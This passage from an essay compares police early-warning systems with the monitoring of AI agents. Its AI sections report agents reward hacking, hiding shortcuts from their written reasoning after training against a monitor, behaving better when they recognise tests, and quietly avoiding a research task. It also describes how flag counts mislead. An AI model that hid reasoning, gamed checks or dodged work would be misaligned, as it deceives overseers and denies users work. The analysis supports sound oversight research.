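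The Chicago result applies to a model that predicts sustained complaints. A model that predicts all complaints would give officers a stronger reason to cut back on police work, because its scores would depend more on how active they are. The test also examined only the scores, not how officers react to them. Stoddard and colleagues think the risk of discouraging police work would be modest if officers understood the scores, but acknowledge that officers who misunderstood them might cut back anyway. That worry is realistic, since some police training has reduced arrests as well as the use of force.

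### When flags become part of training

An AI agent can adapt to a monitor without knowing that it exists. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a flag from the monitor lowers the score, training favours any behaviour that avoids the flag.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its products, in which a penalty for improper shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Terms associated with such shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent (results quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at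 the start of training to 36.4 per cent at the end. In a comparable run where the scoring program could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so penalising the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, the number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801, while unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 112 to about 459. A monitor that relied on mentions would have shown a 10 per cent improvement even though shortcuts had become 26 per cent more common. A cruder monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a 61 per cent improvement.

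*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's announcement of the model, cites the run as an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A 2025 OpenAI experiment had a more mixed result. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), penalising an agent's reasoning reduced its cheating, but the cheating that continued no longer appeared in the reasoning.

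A simple example shows why both results are possible. Suppose that an agent earns 10 points for passing a difficult test and loses 12 if the monitor flags it:

| Behaviour | Chance of passing | Chance of a flag | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 30% | 0% | 3 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 100% | 90% | −0.8 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning omits | 100% | 20% | 7.6 |

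Training will favour shortcuts that the agent doesn't mention in its reasoning. If the agent took a mentioned shortcut every time before training and an unmentioned one every time afterwards, the monitor would flag it 78 per cent less often, even though it cheated just as much. But if the monitor caught 80 per cent of unmentioned shortcuts, those shortcuts would earn only 0.4 points on average, and training would favour honest attempts instead.

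Training an agent on a good monitor's flags may improve its conduct, or it may only teach the agent to misbehave in ways the monitor fails to flag. Flags fall in both cases, so the company cannot tell from the monitor's count which has happened. A low count is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct after training than before it.

Choosing between models can have a similar effect. If a company compares ten versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest flags, it favours versions that behave well, but also versions whose misconduct the monitor tends to miss. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* gives a similar warning about selecting against visible cheating ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning).

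### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. In one excerpt of model reasoning published by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, a model had instructions not to use code for its intermediate calculations. It considered whether anyone could know if it did, concluded that its tool calls would be visible, and decided to obey. Monitoring worked in that case, but a model that obeys for this reason might disobey when it believes no one is watching.

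In an experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat habitually in pursuit of high scores. On a set of impossible coding tasks, this model cheated significantly less when the researchers described the exercise as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that the test called for not cheating. Before the extra training, the same description had made no significant difference. Because the researchers produced this model deliberately, the experiment does not show how common such behaviour is in ordinary models, but it does suggest that training a model to pursue scores can also teach it to pay attention to who is scoring.

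A model can appear to improve when it has only become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 per cent of cases when it does not suspect a test and in 1 per cent when it does. If it recognises 60 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2.2 per cent. If further training raises that share to 90 per cent, the measured rate falls to 1.3 per cent. The model still misbehaves in almost 4 per cent of cases in real work, where it rarely suspects a test.

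Redwood Research points out that developers may cause this problem themselves by training a model on situations designed to tempt it into misconduct. If they generate the training cases and the tests in the same way, and both differ from real use, the model may learn to recognise such cases rather than to behave well.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the 2026 hacking incidents. The models may have recognised that they were being tested, or the tests may not have included situations like those in the incidents. The company has since added tests that do, including a badly configured security exercise with no legitimate solution. If it later trains models on similar exercises, a good result on this test will be weaker evidence that they behave well in deployment.

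Believing that a situation is a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. In those incidents, the models attacked real systems partly because they discounted evidence that the situation was real.

More worryingly, a model might misbehave only where it expects nobody to notice for months. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) concedes that, with such a model, an absence of warning signs would not be sufficient evidence of good intentions. The company considers such behaviour very unlikely in models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because they were too poor at acting covertly to keep it up without some revealing failures. That argument will weaken as models become more capable.

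### Overcautious agents and low targets

An agent can also avoid flags by doing less. It may refuse reasonable tasks, ask for permission at every step or hand back half-finished work. Anthropic's update notes that teaching a model to refuse at the right times requires training it on a balanced mix of requests it should refuse and requests it should carry out. Penalties for misconduct cover only the requests it should refuse.

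Dividing flags by completed tasks does not fully correct for overcaution, because an overcautious agent may avoid the hardest tasks first. Suppose an agent receives 800 easy tasks, with flags in 0.5 per cent of them, and 200 hard ones, with flags in 5 per cent. It has 14 flags in 1,000 tasks, a rate of 1.4 per cent. If it declines half of the hard tasks, it has nine flags in 900, and the rate falls to 1 per cent even though it handles the tasks it accepts as it did before.

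Overcaution can be hard to notice. In another controlled experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make models misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and the company discovered this only three days later, when someone read the experiment's notebook. Mowshowitz partly sympathizes with the reluctance, because such data could be dangerous, but argues that Claude should have refused openly. A monitor designed to detect only harmful actions could easily have rated the work as harmless.

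A company can reduce the number of alerts without changing how its agents behave, by raising the monitor's threshold, narrowing its definition of misconduct or exempting some work from monitoring. Similarly, San Francisco's police could have cut their alerts by about two-thirds just by no longer counting a pointed firearm as a use of force.

A development team has a reason to make such changes if it can release a model only when the count is low. Customers may also prefer low counts, because each flag can interrupt their work and a confirmed one may require them to report an incident. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite or otherwise get around a risk threshold if a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless. He accepts that companies sometimes have to relax their rules, but he wants much stronger reasons when a pending release depends on the change.

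Targets for low counts also penalise honest recording. Chicago's investigators apparently became better at proving complaints, and body-worn cameras probably helped. A police chief with a target for fewer sustained complaints would have had a reason to resist those cameras. It is safer to judge a department or company on how quickly and thoroughly it responds to flags than on how few it has.

### Keeping some evidence independent

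The most direct defence is to keep some indicators out of training. Redwood Research says OpenAI has apparently done this for its models' reasoning, but Anthropic has repeatedly failed to. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the program scoring Claude Mythos Preview could see the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, one of which also had a separate, smaller leak. The August risk report put the share at 5.1 per cent for Mythos Preview and 0.2 to 2.7 per cent for five other models. Anthropic had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

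Redwood Research argues that a simple audit would probably have caught the main error. If 8 per cent of episodes contain a leak, an auditor who checks exactly what the scoring program received in 100 random episodes is almost certain to see one. The smaller leak affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same audit would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding it. A developer can also test for leaks directly by changing only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checking whether the score changes.

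Keeping a model's reasoning out of the training score may not be enough to keep that reasoning informative. Redwood Research suspects that accidental leaks of reasoning into the score are not the main reason Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. It guesses that Claude does not separate its reasoning clearly from its answers, so training on the answers also shapes the reasoning.

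Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to repair the damage with further training. They reward reasoning for its mutual information with the model's answer, which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. This avoids training on any monitor's verdict. They tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. This is encouraging, but reasoning that is a better guide to the answer may not reveal why the model gave that answer.

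A company that confirms misconduct will want to train its models to stop it, and can keep some independent evidence by training on one monitor's flags and reserving a second monitor for measurement. If the number of flags from both monitors falls by half, conduct has probably improved, but if the first count falls by 80 per cent and the second hardly changes, the agent has probably learned only to avoid the first monitor's flags. The second monitor should use different evidence from the first, and it will stop being a useful measure if the company keeps adjusting the training until the second count falls too.

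Indicators are more useful when someone compares them. In Google's run, the model's reasoning suggested that shortcuts were becoming rarer, while its solutions suggested the opposite. A company that looked at only one would have missed the conflict. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue, which is a good reason to also check files, network records and finished work. For police, falling complaints would be more convincing if lawsuits and injuries during arrests fell as well.

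Alongside flag counts, a police department should publish its stops and arrests, and a company should track how many tasks its agents complete, refuse or abandon at each level of difficulty. But these activity counts can become targets as well. If a department flags officers on their uses of force per arrest, as Potsdam does, an officer can improve the ratio by making needless arrests for minor offences. Supervisors should therefore look at the numbers of arrests and of uses of force as well as the ratio.

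Random audits are the best way to check whether a fall in flags reflects a fall in misbehaviour, because they do not depend on the monitor. Mowshowitz argues that every output should have some chance of being checked, however harmless it seems. Auditors should judge runs by the agent's actions and their results, because the agent's reasoning could mislead them just as it could mislead a monitor.

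Suppose 2 per cent of an agent's runs contain an improper shortcut, and the monitor's flags then fall by 40 per cent. In 2,000 random runs from before the fall, auditors would find about 40 shortcuts. In 2,000 random runs from after it, they would find about 24 if shortcuts had fallen as much as flags, but about 40 if only the flags had changed. Each count would typically vary by five or six by chance, so these samples are only just large enough to distinguish the two cases. Reading all 4,000 runs would take 1,000 hours at 15 minutes each.

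## Acting on warnings and measuring whether it helps

Flagged officers usually have fewer complaints the next year even without any intervention, so a before-and-after comparison will make almost any training course look successful. Similarly, a company that corrects an AI agent after a bad week can wrongly credit the correction for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

### Improvement without treatment

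If 1,000 officers all have the same underlying rate of 0.6 complaints a year, chance alone will give about 23 of them three or more complaints in any year, with an average of 3.2. The next year those 23 will average 0.6, like everyone else, a fall of 81 per cent. This is regression to the mean, which means that a group picked for its extreme results will, on average, be closer to normal the next time. If the department had sent the 23 officers on a course, the course would seem to have prevented four-fifths of their complaints.

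Real officers differ in risk, which makes the fall smaller but does not remove it. In the earlier gamma–Poisson example, officers who reach three complaints average 3.4 in the year they are flagged and 1.3 in the next, a fall of 61 per cent without any treatment.

The early evaluations reported falls of about this size. The Council on Criminal Justice lists reductions of 67 per cent in Minneapolis, 62 per cent in New Orleans, 71 per cent among 44 Australian officers and 72.5 per cent among 526 officers in New Zealand. None of these studies had a control group. The New Zealand study is much larger than the others, but a larger sample does not remove regression to the mean.

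New Orleans sent its flagged officers to a four-day class on managing stress and conflict, avoiding complaints and calming people verbally. Walker and colleagues compared complaints against 27 officers in the two years before and after the class, and the total fell from 100 to 34. Officers could be selected for having three or more abuse complaints in 24 months, so the "before" total was high partly because of how they were chosen. If the city's officers differed in risk as much as those in the gamma–Poisson example, complaints would have fallen from 100 to about 58 even without the class.

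The class is only one possible explanation for the remaining drop of 24 complaints. Officers tend to draw fewer complaints as they gain experience, and the department was making other reforms at the time. Worden and colleagues also point out that 74 officers had taken the class, but the analysis left out those who had resigned or been dismissed, who may have been the worst of the group, and those without four full years of data.

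Walker and colleagues warned that they could not separate the effect of the systems from each department's wider drive for accountability, and they had no data on whether officers had simply made fewer arrests. They still called the systems "effective" in their summary, which their data cannot support. The officers gave the New Orleans class an average rating of 7 out of 10. They paid attention to the parts about practical police problems and lost interest in those they found abstract or moralistic. This is useful for designing a course but does not show that the class changed their conduct.

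### Adding a comparison group

The simplest remedy is to find officers with equally bad records who received no intervention. Their complaints will also regress towards the mean, so only an extra fall among the treated officers counts as evidence of a benefit. Evaluators call this the difference in differences:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

In a 2013 study of a large police agency in the north-eastern United States, Worden and colleagues used this approach to evaluate a four-day course taken by 118 officers. They matched each trainee with an untrained officer of the same sex, race and academy class who had the same number of past complaints. Complaints and uses of force fell as much among the matched officers as among the trainees. Arrests fell more among the trainees, so the course may have discouraged police work without improving conduct.

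In this study, the agency chose which officers took the course, possibly for reasons that complaint counts do not capture. Assignment was therefore not random, although the Council on Criminal Justice describes the study as experimental. If supervisors picked officers who were getting worse, the comparison might have hidden some benefit from the course. The result is still much stronger evidence than the falls of 60 or 70 per cent in the uncontrolled studies.

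Worden and colleagues later repeated the exercise in three of the departments they had given pseudonyms. They finished the report in 2018, but the Justice Department received it for release only in November 2025. The table gives complaints per officer a year, averaged over two years on either side of the flag:

| Department (officers in each group) | Treated, before and after | Untreated, before and after | Difference in differences |
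|---|---|---|---|
| Oriskany (19) | 1.6 to 0.7 | 1.1 to 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Chester (19) | 0.95 to 0.51 | 0.52 to 0.48 | −0.40 |
| Potsdam (11) | 2.01 to 0.83 | 1.64 to 1.3 | −0.84 |

All three estimates favour the intervention, but none is statistically significant. In every department, the treated officers also started with more complaints than their matches, so regression to the mean alone could have produced a larger drop. In Oriskany and Chester, the two groups ended up at almost the same level, as one would expect if the treated officers had mostly been unluckier beforehand. The use-of-force results also give no sign of a benefit in those two departments, where the treated officers did slightly worse than their matches.

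Potsdam is the exception. Its treated officers ended with fewer complaints and fewer uses of force than their matches. Worden and colleagues describe any effect there as very small, but "uncertain" would be fairer. A reduction of 0.84 complaints a year is large for officers who started with two, but with only 11 officers in each group, chance variation in the counts gives a 95 per cent range from 1.8 fewer complaints to 0.2 more.

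A convincing study would need far more officers than the 49 treated across the three departments in the table. Suppose flagged officers would average 1.3 complaints in the following year without help, and an intervention prevents a fifth of those complaints. An evaluator would need at least 270 officers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect.

Studies of whole departments avoid this shortage, but they have to separate the system's effect from everything else that changed. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System* found no significant fall in problem behaviour after Phoenix introduced its system. The city's indicators were also poor at identifying officers at risk, so even a good intervention would often have reached the wrong people. A study of 94 agencies that introduced systems between 2003 and 2007, summarised by the Council on Criminal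 Justice, found no significant change in complaints about force either.

Results in Los Angeles were more mixed. Worden and colleagues describe an unpublished analysis in which both force and complaints dropped as soon as the city's new system started. Complaints kept falling, but force then rose a little each month. The analysis had no comparison department, so another reform could have caused the drop. When the same researchers looked at individual officers over the year after a flag, they found slightly less force and slightly more complaints. That analysis counted every flag as an intervention, even though supervisors closed most flags without action, which would have hidden much of any real benefit.

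### Two randomised trials

The most encouraging evidence comes from trials that assigned officers at random. *Promoting Officer Integrity Through Early Engagements and Procedural Justice in the Seattle Police Department* (Owens, Weisburd and colleagues, 2016) tested a short conversation between an officer and a sergeant. The researchers scored incidents by the recent history of the surrounding area, including emergency calls, reports of guns and injuries to officers, and by whether the officer had unusually many sick days, overtime hours or second jobs. Every two weeks, they randomly chose who would have the meeting from among the officers involved in the riskiest incidents in each precinct. Because they randomised after selecting these officers, regression to the mean affected both groups equally.

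The sergeant and the officer discussed a fairly ordinary recent encounter; incidents under disciplinary review were not eligible. The sergeant asked what the officer had expected, what they saw on arrival and whether they would now do anything differently, then asked for feedback on the meeting. The meeting was meant to encourage officers to treat the public as the sergeant had treated them, and to think more carefully in situations they usually handled by habit. Participation was voluntary, but almost 92 per cent of the 241 officers chosen took part.

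Over the following week, officers who had the meeting were about 26 per cent less likely to resolve an incident with an arrest. Over six weeks, they were 12 per cent less likely to do so and less than half as likely to be involved in a use of force. They went to as many incidents as their colleagues and stayed as long, so they had not withdrawn from police work. Complaints did not change.

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's service for rating evidence, reviewed the published results of the same trial and rated the programme "No Effects". It found a significant fall in force, but no significant fall in complaints or in arrests over six weeks. It also counted four measures of activity that had not changed. The rating seems too harsh, because nobody wanted officers to answer fewer calls or leave earlier, and the lack of change in those measures is good. But uses of force are rare, so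 a reduction of more than half over six weeks probably reflects only a few incidents. The Council on Criminal Justice puts the reduction at 15 to 50 per cent, depending on the period.

A replication would help settle the matter. Arnold Ventures' *Promoting Procedurally Just Decision Making by Police* describes a multi-site randomised trial of the same kind of meeting, which the foundation funded for 2023 to 2025.

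The Chicago trial was larger. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (2025), by Oeindrila Dube, Sandy Jo MacArthur and Anuj Shah, reports on a course that taught officers to notice their own stress and consider other explanations for what they saw. It had four sessions of four hours, spread over several weeks so that officers could try out the ideas between them. J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025), a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, gives the design and main figures. The researchers assigned 1,059 officers to the course and 1,011 to a comparison group, whose members took other police training:

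| Over the first four months | Comparison group | Trained officers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal force, per 1,000 officers a month | 38.1 | 29.3 | −23% |
| Discretionary arrests, per 1,000 officers a month | 36.9 | 28.4 | −23% |
| Days off for injury, per officer a month | 1.18 | 0.61 | −49% |

The fall in force is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so chance is a more plausible explanation for it than for the falls in arrests and injuries. Discretionary arrests are those for offences such as disorderly conduct, where officers have a real choice about whether to arrest. The trained officers' overall activity did not fall. J-PAL estimates that the course cost at most $864 per officer and saved $1,057 in injury leave within four months, so it could pay for itself even if the effect on force were smaller than estimated.

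Neither trial tested a full early intervention system. Chicago's researchers did not select officers by their records, and Seattle's selected them mainly by where they worked. Flagged officers may respond better because they have more to improve, or worse because their habits are harder to change. Stoddard and colleagues rely on the Chicago result when they assume that training would prevent a fifth of misconduct. On that assumption, training the officers with the most past complaints, instead of officers chosen at random, would save the city more in lawsuits and investigations than it cost. The calculation is reasonable, but the one-fifth figure comes from a different group of officers and mostly from different outcomes.

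The benefits also faded. In Chicago they were strongest in the first four months and diminished over the year, and in Seattle the effect on arrests halved within six weeks. The fading may partly explain why the earlier studies found no benefit. If a course prevents a fifth of complaints for four months and none after that, the average reduction over two years is about 3 per cent, which is too small for a study of a few dozen officers to detect. Short meetings with a supervisor every few months therefore look more promising than a single four-day class, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

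### What a company can do about an agent

A company has more options than a police department, because it can change an agent's access, its instructions and even the model itself. The times below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared in advance:

| Action | What it can fix | Time needed | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Harm still in progress | Seconds to minutes | Raise a flag on a harmless run and time how long every process takes to stop |
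| Withdraw permissions | Misuse of that access, whatever the cause | Minutes | Attempt the forbidden action from the agent's account, then check that ordinary tasks still work |
| Correct the instructions or environment | Misunderstandings, impossible tasks and faulty tools | Hours to days | Replay the case with and without the correction |
| Restore an earlier version | Problems that came with an update | Minutes to hours | Run both versions on the same tasks |
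| Retrain the model | Tendencies that appear in many deployments | Weeks to months | Use new cases and a monitor that played no part in the training |
| Tell those affected | Harm that other people can still limit | Hours | Check that the right people received the message and acted on it |

Stopping a run is quick, but it doesn't prevent misbehavior in the next one. It can also leave work half done, such as a partly converted database. The company also has to stop any subagents the agent has started, and it may need to quarantine the results. Boston and colleagues require a person to review any critical finding before anyone relies on the system's output. In the earlier password example, the repaired program would stay out of use until someone had checked it.

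Withdrawing an agent's permissions works even before anyone knows why it misbehaved. In the password example, the firm would also have to change the password, since the agent may have copied it into its notes or a log. Withdrawing permissions also prevents the agent from doing legitimate work that needs the same access.

Correcting an agent's instructions requires finding the cause of its mistake, which can be difficult. Huo and colleagues explain that a wrong decision at step 7 of a run may not become visible until step 50, and that even the best models are only modestly accurate at locating the original mistake. The correction also has to be specific enough for the agent to act on, but if it is too specific it may prevent only the exact mistake it describes. For example, an instruction never to open one particular password file would not stop the agent from using other credentials.

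Restoring an earlier version also brings back that version's faults. *Wink* compared misbehaviour in two models that Meta's developers used for coding. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.2 per cent of trajectories and got stuck in loops in 3.6 per cent, compared with 18.7 and 2.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that went back from Opus to Sonnet because of the loops would have about two-fifths fewer of them, but about two-fifths more failures to follow instructions. If the agent keeps notes between runs, the company must restore the earlier notes too, or the old version may repeat the new version's misbehaviour. Restoring an earlier version also doesn't recall emails that the agent has already sent.

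Retraining is the only action in the table that changes the model's tendencies, and usually only the developer can do it. It is also the slowest action, and it may only teach the model to avoid being flagged, so a company should not wait for retraining before limiting the agent's access.

Telling those affected lets them investigate, though it doesn't change the agent. The employee whose password the agent used can check for other misuse, and an outside company can look for an intruder. A short warning on the first day, with a fuller account later, is more useful than a polished report after a month.

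### Corrections during a run

*Wink* also tested corrections on a large scale, and its results show how much a comparison group matters for agents. At Meta, a second model reads a coding agent's trajectory at regular intervals and, if it sees a problem such as a loop or an unrequested change, inserts a correction that the user does not see. An AI judge read the next 15 steps and found that the agent had recovered in 91 per cent of the 5,194 conversations with a single correction.

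That figure has the same weakness as the New Orleans study, because the system steps in when the agent is doing badly and some agents would have recovered anyway. The researchers saw cases in which the agent had recovered on its own before a late correction arrived. When people checked a few dozen of the judge's verdicts, they also found that about one in seven of the recoveries it reported was wrong.

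In a separate test, the researchers let the system detect misbehaviour in some trajectories without correcting it. It found misbehaviour in 18.6 per cent of its checks on those trajectories, compared with 15.1 per cent on trajectories where it also made corrections. The corrections therefore reduced misbehaviour by about 19 per cent, which is useful but far less than 91 per cent. This result is less certain than the published significance test implies, because the test treats the roughly five checks in each trajectory as independent.

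Effects were smaller in a 15-day trial on live traffic. Engineers stepped in 4.2 per cent less often per session, and tool calls failed 4.2 per cent less often. These averages include many sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the benefit in troubled sessions was probably larger. The most common reason corrections failed was that the agent ignored them, which happened in 37 per cent of the failures the researchers examined. Most of the problems concerned reliability, and an agent that deliberately works around a restriction may respond differently to a reminder.

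### Replaying the case

A company replays a case by restoring the original files, tools and instructions and running the task again, as OpenAI did with its misbehaving unreleased model.

One replay proves little, because a model may act differently each time. If the coding agent in the password example misuses the password in 30 per cent of attempts, a single replay has a 70 per cent chance of being clean even if the firm changes nothing. The firm would need nine clean replays in a row before chance became an unlikely explanation, because an unchanged agent would produce such a run only about 4 per cent of the time.

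The firm should also replay the case without the correction. It chose this run because something went wrong, so regression to the mean applies here too. If the misuse happens in only one attempt in 100, almost every replay will be clean and any correction will seem to work. For a fair test, the firm might run the task 40 times with the old instructions and 40 times with the new ones. If the agent misused the password in 12 of the old runs and 3 of the new ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50.

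The result of a replay also depends on where it starts. In the example, the misuse occurred at step 23, so the firm could save time by replaying from step 22, but that would test only the last decision. If the error began at step 7, when the agent misread the task, a correction to the original instructions might appear not to help in the short replay but work well in a replay from the start. Huo and colleagues describe a tool that finds the faulty step and restarts the agent from there with an explanation of the error. The tool repairs runs more successfully when it identifies that step accurately.

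Before replaying a break-in, the firm should replace the real password with a dummy and cut off outside services so that the agent cannot cause another one. The copied environment may behave differently from the original or give the agent signs that it is in a test. A correction that works on one case may not work on similar ones, so the firm should test it with other credentials and folders, and on ordinary tasks to check that the agent has not become too cautious.

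### Staggered rollout

Replays cannot show whether a correction works in everyday use. The firm can test this by introducing the correction in some deployments before others, in random order.

Suppose 40 deployments had 100 minor violations in a bad week. The firm gives new instructions to 20 of them, chosen at random, and waits another week before giving them to the other 20. Each group started with about 50 violations. In the next week, the deployments with new instructions have 15 and the others have 30. A before-and-after comparison would show a 70 per cent reduction in the first group, but violations also fell by 40 per cent in the group without the instructions. The instructions therefore halved the number of violations, from 30 to 15. If the violations were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4 per cent of the time.

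The comparison also accounts for other changes that week, such as the developer updating the model or staff sending the agents easier work, since these affect both groups. The firm should assign whole deployments, rather than single runs, to each group because runs in one deployment may share notes and instructions.

Delaying an urgent fix to run an experiment would be irresponsible. If agents are misusing passwords, the firm should withdraw access everywhere at once. It can test the new instructions later by restoring access to a few randomly chosen deployments at a time, some with the new instructions and some with the old ones plus close supervision.

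Police departments could also randomise early interventions. Seattle ran a randomised experiment under union rules that made participation voluntary, although Worden and colleagues think such experiments are probably not feasible. A department that flags 60 officers and has 30 training places must decide who goes first anyway. Drawing lots would cost almost nothing, and departments could combine their results to reach the hundreds of officers that a proper test requires.

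### Making sure that something happens

A department may require an intervention that the officer never actually receives. Walker and colleagues found that some departments kept no record of what supervisors said in counselling sessions. They worried that a supervisor might tell the officer "not to worry about it", which could reinforce the behaviour that led to the flag. New Orleans guarded against this by requiring supervisors to sign an evaluation of each officer every two weeks for six months. In "Sidney", another department given a pseudonym, a deputy chief chairs a meeting twice a month to review individual plans.

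In the 2014 survey, more than half of the agencies with at least 1,000 officers did not monitor officers after an intervention, even though an officer can most easily go unnoticed in a large department.

Monitoring also has to last long enough. Take the officer described earlier who had three complaints in a year and an estimated underlying rate of 1.2. If the intervention has no effect at all, the chances of a clean record are:

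| Length of monitoring | Chance of no complaints |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 91% |
| Three months | 75% |
| Twelve months | 35% |

A clean month is therefore almost no evidence of improvement. Baltimore's policy is to monitor officers for 30 days at a time, but it partly makes up for this by requiring a firmer response when alerts recur. After a first alert, a written improvement plan is optional. Another alert during the 30 days makes the plan compulsory, and a further one within 12 months involves the officer's whole chain of command.

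For an agent, each action should have a named owner and a deadline. In the password example, a security engineer might have to change the password within an hour, and the person responsible for the deployment might have to narrow its permissions by the end of the day. Someone else should check for recurrence, because the person who made the fix has an interest in calling it a success. The check should count runs rather than days, because a busy deployment might complete as many runs in a week as a quiet one does in a year. If the agent had been misusing credentials about once in 1,000 runs, then by the rule of three the firm would need about 3,000 runs without misuse to show that the rate had fallen.

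The firm should close the case only after this check, and write down beforehand what result would reopen it. Huo and colleagues also recommend recording what triggered each recovery attempt and how it turned out. Over time, the firm would learn from these records which actions work for which problems. Police departments still largely do not know this about their own interventions.

### Duties to report incidents

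State laws now set some deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

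These laws mainly cover grave harm. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an event that kills more than 50 people. Tampering with a model's weights, or stealing them, counts only if someone is hurt as a result. One element of the definition resembles an early warning. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

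An agent's misuse of one password would fall well short of this definition, as would nearly all the flags described so far. The laws therefore cannot replace a company's own follow-up on minor misconduct.

California's deadline also runs from the discovery of an incident, so it does little to speed up a company that fails to recognise one. After an alert on 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in continue. Whether or not the law would have covered those events, a 72-hour deadline starting that day would have expired well before the break-in, and a 15-day deadline in the middle of it. But staff who saw no need to stop the evaluation would probably not have treated the alert as the discovery of an incident, so neither deadline would have started. A legal deadline could even give a company a reason to investigate less, unless regulators also check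 how it handles its alerts.

### How three police systems disappeared

In 2000, Walker and colleagues studied the systems in Miami-Dade, Minneapolis and New Orleans because they seemed to be among the best. All three later stopped functioning.

Miami-Dade's early warning system dated from around 1980, was part of a larger personnel database and had strong support from the department's leaders. Yet by 2007 the department reported that it had no working system, and Worden and colleagues could find no trace of one in 2018. Minneapolis had also had a system, but in 2007 it was proposing to set one up as if for the first time. It started a new one in 2009, but a later federal review found that staff used it inconsistently, had minimal training and had too few interventions to choose from. New Orleans let its system lapse and built another only after a 2012 consent decree required it.

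Wider research by Worden and colleagues suggests that these systems can decline without anyone deciding to close them, because a new chief or administrator may not share a predecessor's commitment. One agency in their survey wrote that its system "faded into obscurity". They do not, however, establish a cause for each city. Walker and colleagues had already described the systems as "high-maintenance" operations and warned departments not to treat them as alarm clocks that would go off by themselves once set. Before they finished their report, they had heard that one of the three systems was deteriorating.

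Money alone does not keep an early warning system working. After a 1996 review found the Los Angeles system ineffective, the city's police commission obtained a federal grant of $175,000 to improve it. When a corruption scandal broke some years later, the department had not spent any of the grant and the system was not working. Oakland spent roughly $6 million on a system that began in 2017. For six weeks that year, the system failed to record arrests, and it had no way to alert anyone that data was missing.

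An AI company could also lose its monitoring without noticing. The engineer who maintains the alerts may leave, or a software update may stop the logs from reaching the monitor, and the lack of alerts would look like good behaviour. The company can catch such a failure by sending a planted case through the whole process every week and checking that a person receives the flag and acts on it in time. It should also compare the number of trajectories the monitor received with the number the agents produced, which would expose a gap like Oakland's within a day.
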